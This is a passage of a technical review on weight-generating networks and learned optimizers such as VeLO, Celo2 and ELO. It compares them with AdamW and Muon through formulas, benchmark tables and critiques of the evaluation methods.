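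Generators did worse on new datasets. One trained on networks for 30 image datasets produced weights for CIFAR-10 that scored 8.05%, no better than chance. The weights were still a useful starting point for training, as pretrained weights are. After one epoch of fine-tuning they reached 85.66%, compared with 44.50% from random weights. The gain was small for vision transformers larger than any in the training collection. After 100 epochs, a model with 85 million weights scored 69.16% from generated weights and 68.57% from random ones.

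Soro and colleagues traced much of the failure to the transformer that predicts tokens. When the autoencoder compressed and restored a trained network with a larger architecture that was not in the training data, the network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 35.33% to 34.50%. When the transformer received the first three quarters of the correct tokens and predicted the rest, accuracy fell to 21.58%.

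### Three hundred language models

The strongest evidence that a generator can do more than copy comes from *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026). Biggs, Soro and colleagues trained 300 language models with the GPT-2 design, 100 each at 51, 124 and 355 million weights. Models of the same size differ only in random seed and in their mixture of five kinds of training text: web pages, books, mathematics, computer code and French. At each size, 80 models each have a different blend, and the other 20 have a single kind of text, with four models per kind.

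To save computation, Biggs and colleagues trained a single model of each size, the trunk, for the first 85% of the steps. They then copied it 100 times and trained each copy on its own mixture for the remaining 15%. A collection therefore takes about as much computation as 16 complete runs. Because all its models descend from the same trunk, their weights don't need to be aligned.

PCA reduces each model to 50 numbers. A flow-matching network with about 51,000 weights then learns to turn noise and five mixture proportions into 50 such numbers. It trains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

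To test the method on new mixtures, Biggs and colleagues trained 85 generators, each without the models for one mixture. They then used each generator to produce models for its missing mixture and compared these with the real model trained on that mixture. The score is the average absolute percentage difference in perplexity over the five kinds of text, so lower is better.

| Source of the model | 51 million | 124 million | 355 million |
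|---|---|---|---|
| Second real model trained on the same mixture | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| The real model, compressed to 50 numbers and restored | 1.80 | 1.93 | 2.46 |
| Flow-matching generator | 4.05 | 4.17 | 5.11 |
| Real model with the nearest other mixture | 5.75 | 5.79 | 6.01 |
| Quadratic formula in the mixture proportions | 6.54 | 7.27 | 7.88 |
| Linear formula in the mixture proportions | 9.64 | 11.28 | 12.66 |
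| The trunk, without the last 15% of training | 12.72 | 11.48 | 11.42 |
| Average of the trained models, ignoring the mixture | 12.43 | 12.66 | 13.57 |

Copying the nearest model is the relevant baseline for memorization, because a generator that had only stored its collection could at best match it. This generator did better on average at every size, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. It beat the nearest model on 61 of the 85 mixtures at 51 and 124 million weights, and on only 43 at 355 million.

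The formulas are also an important check, because a generative model would be unnecessary if they did as well. A quadratic formula predicts 94.8% of the variation in the five most important numbers of a code, but it scores two to three points worse than the generator in the table. It is not entirely clear what the formula rows measure. An appendix describes decoding the quadratic formula's output into weights, but according to the caption of a chart of the same results, the formulas predict perplexity directly. If the caption is right, the table does not show how well a network built from the formula would perform.

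The averages also combine two very different cases.

| Mixtures | Method | 51 million | 124 million | 355 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 blends | Generator | 2.66 | 2.57 | 3.39 |
| 80 blends | Nearest model | 4.43 | 4.26 | 4.37 |
| Five pure mixtures | Generator | 26.27 | 29.79 | 32.65 |
| Five pure mixtures | Nearest model | 26.83 | 30.38 | 32.23 |

A blend usually has similar blends around it in the collection, so its model lies between known ones and the generator comes close to the limit set by compression. A pure mixture lies at the edge, so when its own models are removed the generator has to extrapolate and does no better than copying the nearest model. Poor coverage also hurt a generator trained only on the pure mixtures, which had errors of 25% to 36%, worse than using the trunk unchanged.

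In another check for memorization, Biggs and colleagues compared how close generated codes and held-out real codes were to the training data. The check did not detect copying in any of its eight trials, but each trial had only four to nine held-out models, and the researchers do not rely on it. The generated models are pulled towards the middle of the collection. As the share of one kind of text in the requested mixture rises, their perplexity on that text falls only 42% to 54% as fast as it does for real models. A classifier could tell their codes from real ones in 40 of 41 cases.

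Biggs and colleagues fitted the PCA compression to all 100 models, including those they later held out, so each held-out model helped define the codes used to predict it. The generator never received the held-out model's own code, which limits the leak. But a new mixture would have no trained model to include in the fit, and they report that leaving the test models out of the fit makes their distances from the rest much larger. The error on a new mixture is therefore probably higher than the table indicates, by an unknown amount.

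The shared trunk further limits what the result shows, because the trunk alone is already within 11% to 13% of the target perplexities and the generator only has to predict what the last 15% of training adds. It is unknown whether the method would work for language models trained separately from the beginning. Anyone who has the trunk could train a real model for a new mixture with 15% of a full run, while the generator needs about a hundred such branches first. The generator would save computation only for someone who wants a great many mixtures and can accept the error.

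The models' general ability is too low to serve as another test. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the real models scored between 25% and 27%, where guessing gives 25%. The generated models did about as well, but Biggs and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that the models are equally able or that the benchmark failed to measure their ability.

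### Better than the collection?

Except for G.pt, which lets the user specify a target loss, these generators are trained only to produce weights like those in their collections, with no reward for outperforming them. Even G.pt, when given a target loss of zero, produced weights that resembled the final checkpoints of ordinary training runs.

Some generated networks score above the average of the trained networks their generator learned from. DeepWeightFlow's ResNet-20 classifiers reached 75.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.6% for the 100 trained ones. But the trained networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the best of them were probably at least as good as the generated ones. Soro and colleagues' generated adapters for a vision transformer averaged 78.8% over six image datasets, compared with 73.1% for an existing method with equally small adapters. Their generator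 learned from the five best adapters for each dataset, but the comparison doesn't include those adapters' accuracy, so they may already have been just as accurate.

Averaging explains p-diff's gains, and something similar happens in the language models. On HellaSwag's blended mixtures, the generated models at 51 and 124 million weights gave slightly higher probability to the correct continuations than the real models. Biggs and colleagues found most of that gain in real models that they had only compressed and restored, which removes some of the differences between individual runs. They also averaged pairs of models trained on the same mixture, and the average beat both members in 59 of 60 pairs. For pairs trained on different mixtures at 355 million weights, the average beat both members in only 5 of 20.

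The evidence so far suggests that these generators can interpolate within a densely sampled family of trained networks. The generator in the language-model study does so without anyone having to interpret individual weights, and it chooses better combinations than a simple formula or the nearest neighbour. But every model it produces is a weighted sum of 100 networks trained by gradient descent, and it loses its advantage when the requested mixture lies outside their range.

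## How learned optimizers compute updates and how they are trained

Unlike a network that generates finished weights, a learned optimizer replaces only the rule that computes each step of an ordinary training loop. Researchers train the optimizer on many small tasks, a process called meta-training, and then use it to train other networks. Learned optimizers compete with two hand-written formulas: AdamW, long the standard choice for large models, and Muon, which dates from 2024.

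### The hand-written rules

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight w. One, m, averages recent gradients and is called momentum. The other, v, averages their squares. With gradient g at step t, the rule is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), which correct for both averages starting at zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

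In the two-weight network of the first training example, the gradient entries were −4 and −2, so plain gradient descent moved the first weight twice as far as the second. On AdamW's first step, m̂/√v̂ is −4/4 = −1 for the first weight and −2/2 = −1 for the second, so both weights rise by η (ignoring weight decay). Dividing by √v̂ removes the scale of the gradient, which can differ greatly between layers.

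AdamW treats each weight separately. Muon works on a whole weight table W with gradient table G:

M ← βM + G

W ← W − η · orth(M)

The function orth keeps the directions of M but makes their strengths roughly equal. If the singular value decomposition is M = UΣVᵀ, the ideal result is UVᵀ, with every singular value replaced by 1. A few strong directions usually dominate M, and equalising the strengths gives the weaker directions more influence on the update.

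Computing the decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with the Newton–Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplication. It divides M by its overall size to get X, then repeats this step five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each pass keeps the directions unchanged and turns every singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. For a matrix with singular values 10 and 1, the division gives 0.995 and 0.0995, and five passes bring these to about 0.70 and 0.71, which removes the tenfold difference. Muon applies this rule to the hidden weight matrices, while Adam updates embeddings and one-dimensional weights such as biases.

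### A small network applied to every weight

A learned optimizer replaces these formulas with a neural network. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard design called small_fc, which receives 39 numbers for each weight of the target network.

| Input for one weight | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Its gradient and its current value | 2 |
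| Momentum, averaged over roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps | 3 |
| The running average of its squared gradient, and the inverse square root of that average | 2 |
| Each momentum divided by the square root of that average | 3 |
| Averages of squared gradients over its row and its column, their inverse square roots, and the gradient and momentum rescaled by them | 18 |
| The number of steps taken so far, on 11 scales | 11 |

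These numbers pass through two hidden layers of 32 units, about 2,400 weights in total. The network returns a direction d and a magnitude m (a different quantity from AdamW's momentum), which give the update:

Δθ = λ₁ · d · exp(λ₂ · m)

θ ← θ − Δθ

Both λ₁ and λ₂ are usually 0.001, which keeps the steps small at the start of meta-training, when the outputs are still arbitrary. Because m is inside an exponential, raising it by 693 doubles the step, whatever its size.

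Momentum divided by √v is AdamW's step without bias correction or weight decay. A network that copied this input to d would come close to reproducing Adam, so the rules that meta-training searches include one similar to Adam.

The same small network runs once for every weight of the target, so it works on targets of any size and is equivariant to reordering the target's hidden neurons without any special design.

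### From one LSTM per weight to VeLO

Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016) applied a recurrent network, an LSTM, to each weight, and it trained small networks to a lower loss than SGD or Adam did. This required a lot of computation because the optimizer had to repeat its work for every weight. Designs from 2017 onwards therefore moved part of the work to recurrent networks that run once per weight table, and by 2022 the network that runs for every weight could have fewer than 200 weights of its own.

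A network this small did well on single tasks but lacked the capacity for many different ones. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, solved this with a hypernetwork. For each weight table, an LSTM with 512 hidden units receives summary statistics of the gradients, the recent course of the loss, and the fraction of training completed. All the LSTMs exchange information through a shared signal. Each then outputs two things:

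1. A list of mixing coefficients. VeLO stores a bank of small networks, each with two hidden layers of four units, and adds up their weights in these proportions. The resulting network computes d for every weight in the table.
2. A single number c, which sets the step size for the whole table.

The update is 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · c) · ‖p‖, where ‖p‖ is the overall size of the table's current weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, the LSTM runs once and the tiny network runs 16.8 million times, so the LSTM provides almost all of the flexibility but adds almost no computation.

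Running the tiny network still takes time, and in tests by Metz and colleagues, VeLO took 46 times as long per weight as SGD. This slowdown matters less for a large model, where computing the gradients takes far longer than applying them. They estimated an overhead of about 2% for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, but in their own experiments the overhead ranged from minimal to as much time as the rest of training.

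VeLO has no learning rate to tune, but it requires the total number of training steps in advance (*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, 2023). It uses this number to calculate how much of the run remains.

### Why gradients through a long run explode

In one unroll, the learned optimizer trains a target network for T steps. The meta-loss is either the target's average loss over all the steps or its loss at the end. Meta-training changes the optimizer's weights, φ, to lower the meta-loss averaged over many tasks.

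In principle, backpropagation could supply the gradient by treating the T training steps as one network with T layers, but it would have to store every intermediate state of the target. A more basic problem is that the target's weights can grow exponentially over those steps. Suppose the target has a single weight θ and loss θ²/2, so that its gradient is θ, and the optimizer's only adjustable number is a step size α. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − α. With α = 2.1 the factor is −1.1, so the magnitude of θ grows by 10% at every step and almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

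Starting from θ = 1, the final loss is (1 − α)²⁰⁰/2, and its derivative with respect to α is −100(1 − α)¹⁹⁹. This derivative is about 17 billion at α = 2.1 and about 0.00000008 at α = 1.9, where θ shrinks. No single meta-learning rate could suit both gradients. For real targets, which have many weights and curved losses, the meta-loss can also become jagged, so that a tiny change in φ leads to a very different trained network. The gradient at one point then gives little information about the overall slope.

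### Estimating the slope from losses alone

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid backpropagation through the unroll. They smooth the meta-loss L by averaging it over random perturbations ε of the optimizer's weights, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

J(φ) = average of L(φ + ε)

The gradient of J follows from the formula for the bell curve. The perturbed weights x = φ + ε have a probability density proportional to exp(−‖x − φ‖²/2σ²). Its derivative with respect to φ is the density itself times (x − φ)/σ², which is ε/σ². Therefore:

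∇J(φ) = (1/σ²) · average of ε · L(φ + ε)

In practice, each perturbation comes with its opposite, which removes much of the noise:

∇J(φ) ≈ (1/2σ²) · average of ε · [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)]

If L(φ) = φ², the true slope at φ = 3 is 6. With σ = 0.1 and a perturbation of 0.1, the losses at φ = 3.1 and φ = 2.9 are 9.61 and 8.41. Multiplying their difference, 1.2, by 0.1/0.02 gives 6. Perturbations of other sizes give different estimates, but the average over all perturbations is 6.

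ES only has to run the target's training and record losses, so it needs little memory and works even with scores that have no gradient, such as accuracy. But each pair of runs gives only one number for adjusting all the optimizer's weights, so a usable estimate takes many pairs. Meta-training is also very slow if every run must finish before φ can change.

### Persistent evolution strategies

One shortcut is to cut the unroll into segments of K steps and update φ after each one. Truncated ES does this, starting all the perturbed runs of a segment from the same state of the target. Its gradient estimate therefore leaves out the effect of the optimizer's earlier steps on that state, which favours rules that lower the loss quickly at the expense of later progress.

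Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed this bias. Their derivation pretends that each segment s has its own copy φ_s of the optimizer's weights, with its own perturbation ε_s. The gradient with respect to φ is the sum of the gradients with respect to the copies, so with S segments ES gives:

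∇J = (1/σ²) · average of (ε₁ + … + ε_S)(L₁ + … + L_S)

The loss L_s in segment s cannot depend on perturbations that come later, and these average to zero, so their products with L_s drop out. What remains is:

∇J = (1/σ²) · average of Σ_s ξ_s L_s, where ξ_s = ε₁ + … + ε_s

Each term needs only the loss of the current segment and a running total of past perturbations. The procedure, persistent evolution strategies (PES), is:

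1. Start many copies of the target, each with a running total ξ = 0.
2. For each copy, draw a new ε, train the copy for K steps with the optimizer φ + ε, and add ε to ξ.
3. Multiply each copy's ξ by its loss in this segment, average over the copies, divide by σ², and use the result to update φ.
4. Continue with the next segment from wherever each copy now is, without resetting it.

A two-segment example shows what the running total adds. Suppose the loss in the second segment equals φ₁, the value used in the first, so the correct gradient is 1. Truncated ES multiplies this loss by ε₂, which is independent of it, so its gradient estimate averages 0. PES multiplies the loss by ε₁ + ε₂, and because φ₁ includes ε₁, its estimate averages 1.

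Vicol and colleagues tested PES on a learned optimizer that trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier for 1,000 steps. With segments of four steps, φ changed 250 times per unroll instead of once, and PES reached a lower meta-loss than truncated ES and varied less between random starts. Its gradient estimates are unbiased for the smoothed loss, which equals the original loss only in special cases. Because φ changes during an unroll, each copy's state also partly reflects outdated versions of the optimizer. In a small test on text, the noise in the estimate fell at first as the number of segments grew, then rose steadily.

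### Three recipes and what they cost

Meta-training budgets for learned optimizers have differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) returned to one fixed network for all weights, with two hidden layers of eight units. ELO, a method from Huang and colleagues, kept that design and changed the meta-training.

| | VeLO | Celo2 | ELO applied to Celo2 |
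|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Image classifiers, autoencoders, small language models and other learned optimizers | Four sets of 8 by 8 pixel images, classified by small networks | The same four |
| Steps per unroll | 200 to 20,000, later up to 200,000 | 100 to 2,000 | 100 to 2,000, often continuing an earlier unroll |
| Gradient estimate | ES on complete unrolls | PES in segments of 50 steps | PES in segments of 50 steps |
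| Meta-loss | Loss at the end | Average loss | Imitation at first, then average loss |
| Computation | About 4,000 TPU-months | 4.5 GPU-hours | About 6.4 GPU-hours |

VeLO's meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPUs. Each update of φ used 10,000 to 40,000 tasks, all trained to completion. Metz and colleagues chose complete unrolls because they wanted to minimize the loss at the end of training, which is awkward to do when training is split into segments, and because complete unrolls reduced the traffic between machines. To keep the computation manageable, they trained a separate network to predict how long each task would take, and sampled fast tasks more often. They also varied the tasks, for example by rescaling weights, delaying gradients or lowering numerical precision.

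Celo2 needed roughly 650,000 times fewer chip-hours, although the chips differ. Two choices explain much of its performance on this small budget. In each task, the target's initial weights are multiplied by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so the optimizer cannot rely on one typical scale. The network's output is also divided by its own root-mean-square size, so the network only has to produce the pattern of the update across a table. Moudgil and colleagues tested each choice by training a language model with 30 million weights, using a simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalization. The final loss was 3.812 with both choices, 4.417 without the random scaling and 3.961 without the normalised output. Using only d also helped, as the loss rose to 3.900 when the magnitude m was included.

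The figure of 4.5 GPU-hours covers one meta-training run and excludes the runs for the variants that Moudgil and colleagues rejected, roughly a dozen in their published comparisons alone. They meta-trained Celo2 only on tiny images but chose its design based on its results on a language model.

Huang and colleagues start from the observation that most meta-training is repetitive. Every unroll begins with a random target, so the optimizer practises the easy early steps over and over and rarely reaches the later ones, where it tends to fail. ELO changes the unroll in four ways:

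1. With probability 0.8, an unroll continues from a saved state instead of a random target.
2. At every step, both the learned optimizer and an expert, which is AdamW or Muon, propose new weights for the target. The target moves to a weighted average of the two proposals. The expert's share falls from 100% to zero over the course of meta-training.
3. The meta-loss shifts in the same proportion from imitating the expert to lowering the target's loss. The imitation part compares the two updates, with 70% of the score for their direction and 30% for their length.
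4. After the unroll, the state with the lowest loss becomes the new saved state.

Saved states let meta-training with unrolls of at most 2,000 steps reach much later stages of training. When Huang and colleagues used a 0.9 probability of continuing from a saved state, the latest step reached was 91,221, compared with 5,153 at a probability of 0.1. Saved states alone made meta-training unstable, because the optimizer was trained on difficult late stages before it could handle early ones. Imitating an expert optimizer fixed this. The best expert was AdamW for small_fc and Muon for Celo2, probably because small_fc lacks the matrix operations needed to copy Muon.

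Meta-training ELO took 6 hours 25 minutes on one GPU, compared with 5 hours 11 minutes for Celo2 in the same setup. The tasks are so small that moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, so these times are a poor guide to what meta-training on larger tasks would need. Language models again influenced the settings, since the probability of 0.8 came from a comparison on GPT-2 training, while a test on small images favoured 0.1.

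### What people still supply in Celo2

VeLO computes its own step sizes, and meta-training alone produced its schedule of rising and then falling steps. Celo2 leaves much more to people:

- **Orthogonalization.** Five Newton–Schulz passes, with the same formula as Muon's, turn the network's output into the update.
- **AdamW for one-dimensional weights.** Biases and similar weights, along with embeddings, don't use the learned rule.
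- **The learning-rate schedule.** In the language-model runs, the rate rises for the first 5% of steps and then falls along a cosine curve to zero.
- **Tuning.** For language models, Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay.
- **The inputs.** People chose the running averages and how fast each one forgets.

The learned part of Celo2 is a network with a few hundred weights. One variant of Celo2 rescales each update the same way as a recent version of Muon, and differs from it only in orthogonalizing the network's output instead of the momentum. A simpler version, Celo2-base, applies the learned rule to every weight without orthogonalization or AdamW. It trained GPT-2 stably, but adding each hand-written part improved the result.

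Moudgil and colleagues' previous optimizer, Celo, used both a learned update rule and a learned schedule. They dropped the learned schedule because they blame it for Celo's failure on large tasks. They leave the problem of learning a schedule that works for every task to future work.

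## Learned optimizers compared with AdamW and Muon

In published tests, learned optimizers usually beat AdamW on models of up to 1.3 billion weights, mostly by small margins. They are about level with Muon at 124 million weights and behind it at 1.3 billion. Nearly all of these tests give each optimizer the same number of training steps. The ranking can change when they get the same training time instead, and it also depends on how much each optimizer was tuned.

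### VeLO without tuning

Metz and colleagues presented VeLO in 2022 as an optimizer that works on new tasks without tuning. According to *PyLO* (Janson, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), they reported that untuned VeLO beat NadamW, a close relative of AdamW, even after careful tuning of NadamW and its learning-rate schedule.

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) disputes this. The paper tested VeLO on AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that measures how long an optimizer takes to reach a set target on fixed hardware. It concluded that VeLO has a critical setting that needs tuning for each problem, does not reliably find better solutions than its competitors, and does not lower the training loss any faster.

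Janson and colleagues got better results from VeLO. They ported it from JAX to PyTorch, a more popular library, and compared it with tuned Adam using a cosine learning-rate schedule. They also tested μLO, a learned optimizer meta-trained on unrolls of only 1,000 steps.

| Task | Run | VeLO | Adam | μLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, vision transformer with 86 million weights | 150,000 steps | 78.39% | 77.22% | 62.14% |
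| Final loss on web text, GPT-2 design with 355 million weights | 10 billion tokens | 2.89 | 2.91 | 3.18 |

The lead on images is clear, but a loss difference of 0.02 means only about 2% lower perplexity, and the comparison doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs. VeLO's main advantage here is that it needed no learning-rate search.

The image figure for μLO is its peak, because training diverged after 65,000 steps. Adding a hand-written cosine schedule kept μLO stable for all 150,000 steps, and it reached 71%. The same schedule made little difference to VeLO, whose meta-training had included runs of up to 200,000 steps.

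According to Moudgil and colleagues, VeLO fails to generalize to models with more than 600 million weights, although its meta-training used about ten times the computation used for GPT-3. They also found that VeLO stalled at low scores on Atari games, a weakness that Metz and colleagues had reported themselves.

### Celo2 and ELO up to 1.3 billion weights

In the table below, "ELO" means Celo2 after ELO meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues ran the Atari test, Huang and colleagues ran the ImageNet tests, and both groups trained language models.

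| Model and task | Run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons | 10 million game steps | Celo2 level with AdamW |
| ResNet-50 (26 million weights), ImageNet | 50,000 steps | ELO 76.11%, AdamW 75.81%, Celo2 75.76% |
| Language model, 30 million weights | 0.6 billion tokens | Celo2 and ELO ahead of AdamW, ELO ahead of Muon |
| Vision transformer (86 million weights), ImageNet | 50,000 steps | ELO 76.42%, Celo2 75.86%, AdamW 74.03% |
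| GPT-2 design, 124 million weights | 2.5 billion tokens | Celo2 about level with Muon, ELO ahead of Muon |
| GPT-3 design, 1.3 billion weights | 10 to 13 billion tokens | Celo2 and ELO ahead of AdamW, Muon ahead of ELO |

Training stayed stable even though the largest of these models, with 1.3 billion weights, is about a million times the size of the networks in Celo2's meta-training. But both groups trained the largest model only briefly, on 10 or fewer tokens per weight, whereas they followed the usual guideline of about 20 for the smaller models. Moudgil and colleagues say they lacked the computation for more.

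The Celo2 paper uses a fairly strong AdamW baseline. Moudgil and colleagues started from the best AdamW settings in earlier work and then tuned the weight decay as well. The earlier search was wider than their own search for Celo2, covering, for example, 13 learning rates instead of seven for the 30-million-weight model.

The Celo2 paper's claim about speed on images is weaker. In the paper's 50,000-step ImageNet run, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, although VeLO's meta-training had included vision transformers and ImageNet. But VeLO aims for the lowest loss at the end of the planned run, so a fairer test would compare Celo2 at step 25,000 with a VeLO run planned for 25,000 steps. With every optimizer in this experiment, the model also began to overfit at about 66% test accuracy, so the loss curves mostly show how fast each optimizer fits the training data.

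ELO's wins over Muon call for similar caution, because Huang and colleagues made design choices using the two model sizes at which ELO won. They compared expert optimizers for ELO to imitate on the 30-million-weight language model, and made the final choice of how often to resume from saved states on the 124-million-weight one. The resume setting came mostly from experiments with the simpler small_fc design, so the choice may not have favoured Celo2 by much. But the 1.3-billion-weight model, where Muon won, is the only clean test of the three, because they made neither choice on it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-written ones, and attribute this to meta-training on only four tiny tasks.

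### How much the learned network adds to Muon

Celo2 uses Muon's orthogonalization, so any advantage over AdamW may come more from orthogonalization than from the learned network. Moudgil and colleagues separated the two effects in their GPT-2 test with 124 million weights by including the variant of Celo2 that differs from Muon only in the learned network.

| Optimizer | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2, variant with Muon's step size | 3.35588 |
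| Muon | 3.35636 |
| Celo2, default | 3.36785 |

The Celo2 variant's lead of 0.0005 is too small to mean anything without repeated runs. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Muon reached a loss of 3.224 on a model with 520 million weights. Changing one of Muon's chosen settings at a time raised the loss to as much as 3.271, an increase about 100 times as large as the variant's lead.

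The tuning was also uneven. Moudgil and colleagues tried ten learning rates for Muon, spread over a factor of 10,000, and seven for each of the two Celo2 variants, spread over a factor of 100. Celo2 therefore had a finer search and two chances to beat Muon. But Celo2 had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run, so the learned network may help in the middle of training even if the advantage is gone by the end.

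*OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of Muon's components on a language model with 350 million weights. AdamW reached a perplexity of 17.78. Removing its division by √v, which evens out the step sizes, raised perplexity to 70.74. Adding orthogonalization then lowered it to 16.86, and two smaller refinements brought it to Muon's 16.60. Orthogonalization therefore accounts for about three quarters of Muon's gain over AdamW. Celo2 borrows this step and computes it with a fixed formula.

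ELO improved on the original Celo2 at all three language-model sizes without changing the formula around the network, which is some evidence that the learned part matters too. At 1.3 billion weights, however, ELO still did worse than Muon.

### Equal steps and equal hours

An optimizer that makes more progress per step can still train a network more slowly if its steps take longer. Janson and colleagues timed one training step on a single A100 GPU, in milliseconds.

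| Model and batch | Computing the gradient | Adam's update | VeLO's update, simple code | VeLO's update, optimized code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 32 images | 56 | 5 | 585 | 114 |
| GPT-2 with 355 million weights, 4 passages | 590 | 20 | 2,379 | 284 |

With the optimized code, a GPT-2 step takes 43% longer with VeLO than with Adam. In the same time, Adam could process 43% more text, which might well reduce the loss by more than VeLO's lead of 0.02.

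The overhead shrinks in larger runs. Computing the gradient takes longer with a larger batch, but updating the weights does not. If each GPT-2 step used sixteen of these small batches, VeLO's update would add only about 3%. Spreading the update over several GPUs also helps. For a language model with 125 million weights trained on four GPUs, a whole step took 13% longer with VeLO and 2% longer with Muon than with Adam.

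Celo2 also uses more memory than Adam. Adam stores three numbers per weight, including the weight itself, while Celo2 stores about five because it maintains three momentum averages. At 4 bytes per number, these take up roughly 16 gigabytes for Adam and 26 for Celo2 on the model with 1.3 billion weights. Moudgil and colleagues also measured Celo2's running time at about 1.3 times Adam's, and attribute the difference to orthogonalization. Celo2-base, which omits that step, takes as long as Adam.

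Orthogonalization also adds to Muon's training time, and here comparing by hours instead of steps does reverse the ranking for language models. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained two small language models and two vision transformers with Muon and AdamW, starting each pair of runs from the same initial weights. With equal data, Muon won every main comparison. With equal time, Muon still led on images but AdamW led on language, because the reference code for Muon's update took up more than half of the training time. Janson and colleagues measured an overhead of only 2% in their test, so the result depends heavily on the code, the batch size and the hardware.

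### Tuning, seeds and who ran the test

VeLO is the only optimizer in these comparisons that needs no search over learning rates. Celo2's best learning rate fell from 0.000464 on the language model with 30 million weights to 0.00002 on the one with 1.3 billion, a factor of about 23. AdamW's best rate fell by a factor of about 100. Using either optimizer's best rate for the small model on the large one would probably give a poor run, so the rate has to be tuned again at each size.

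Studies disagree about whether Muon or AdamW is more sensitive to the choice of settings. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* reports the expected shortfall from the best setting, averaged over the validation curve, when only one setting is tried, picked at random from a fixed pool. The shortfall is 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. Li and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they tested each optimizer at its best learning rate and at five times and one-fifth of that rate. At the highest rate, AdamW's perplexity rose sharply, while Muon's rose moderately. Their test covers only three learning rates for a single model, so the disagreement may come from the range of settings.

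Copying settings from one optimizer to another is a more obvious mistake. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon's best learning rate in fine-tuning is about a third of AdamW's. Comparing the two at AdamW's best rate would make Muon look worse than it is.

Settings outside the optimizer, such as the amount of data augmentation (random changes to the images), also affect the comparison. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found that learned optimizers overfitted with the amount that suits AdamW and did best with more, while AdamW got worse with more. They therefore tuned the amount separately for each method, which is fair because a single fixed amount could have favoured either side.

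Their ImageNet comparison leaves out Muon. When Li and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, Muon reached 77.38% accuracy and AdamW reached 72.15%. If Muon has a similar advantage on ImageNet, ELO's 2.4-point lead over AdamW does not show that it is the best choice for vision transformers.

Repeated runs are the main safeguard against chance, but the evidence from them is uneven. Huang and colleagues' ImageNet results average three random seeds. For ResNet-50, AdamW's three runs had a standard deviation of 0.07 points, so Celo2, which trails by 0.05, is tied with AdamW, while ELO's lead of 0.30 is probably real. Moudgil and colleagues used five seeds for the Atari games. The case for large-scale use depends on the language-model comparisons, which report a single loss per optimizer.

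The same few people also ran most of the tests. Eugene Belilovsky co-authored the papers on PyLO, Celo2 and ELO, and James Harrison co-authored those on VeLO and ELO. Researchers who test their own optimizer know how to get the best from it and decide which baselines to include. The AlgoPerf evaluation of 2023, the only test here with a clearly different perspective, is also the least favourable to learned optimizers.

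### Muon and AdamW in a broad benchmark

Li and colleagues compared 24 optimizers on language models of four sizes. None of the 24 is a learned neural network, but the benchmark shows how strong the hand-designed alternatives are and how easily a ranking changes. The table gives perplexity for three of them on 256-token passages of web text.

| Optimizer | 60 million weights | 130 million | 350 million | 1 billion | Update time at 1 billion (ms) |
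|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 30.08 | 23.18 | 17.78 | 14.48 | 18.6 |
| Muon | 28.26 | 21.81 | 16.60 | 13.72 | 379.0 |
| Lion | 35.94 | 25.56 | 19.30 | 17.02 | 12.5 |

Muon beat AdamW at every size in this test, using half the optimizer memory but taking about 20 times as long per update. APOLLO was the best optimizer at a billion weights (13.53). It saves memory by storing compressed running averages.

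The ranking changed when Li and colleagues moved to passages of 32,000 tokens. At a billion weights, APOLLO's perplexity rose to 35.40, while AdamW's rose only to 21.87. The researchers suggest that gradients from long texts have a more complicated structure, which APOLLO's compression loses. In a wider test on long passages, with two model sizes and four architectures, Muon beat AdamW in four of the eight cases. It did worse on the standard transformer with a billion weights, where its perplexity was 19.86 and AdamW's was 18.90. SOAP, which also works on whole weight tables, came first in seven of the eight cases, but its update took more than 70 times as long as AdamW's in the short-passage test at a billion weights.

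The language models in the Celo2 and ELO tests processed passages of at most 2,048 tokens, so these learned optimizers may, like APOLLO, do well on short passages but not on long ones. Li and colleagues also warn that many apparent improvements over AdamW shrink or disappear after AdamW is retuned. Their warning applies to their own results too, since they tuned only each optimizer's settings and kept the data, architecture and schedule fixed.

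### What large training runs use

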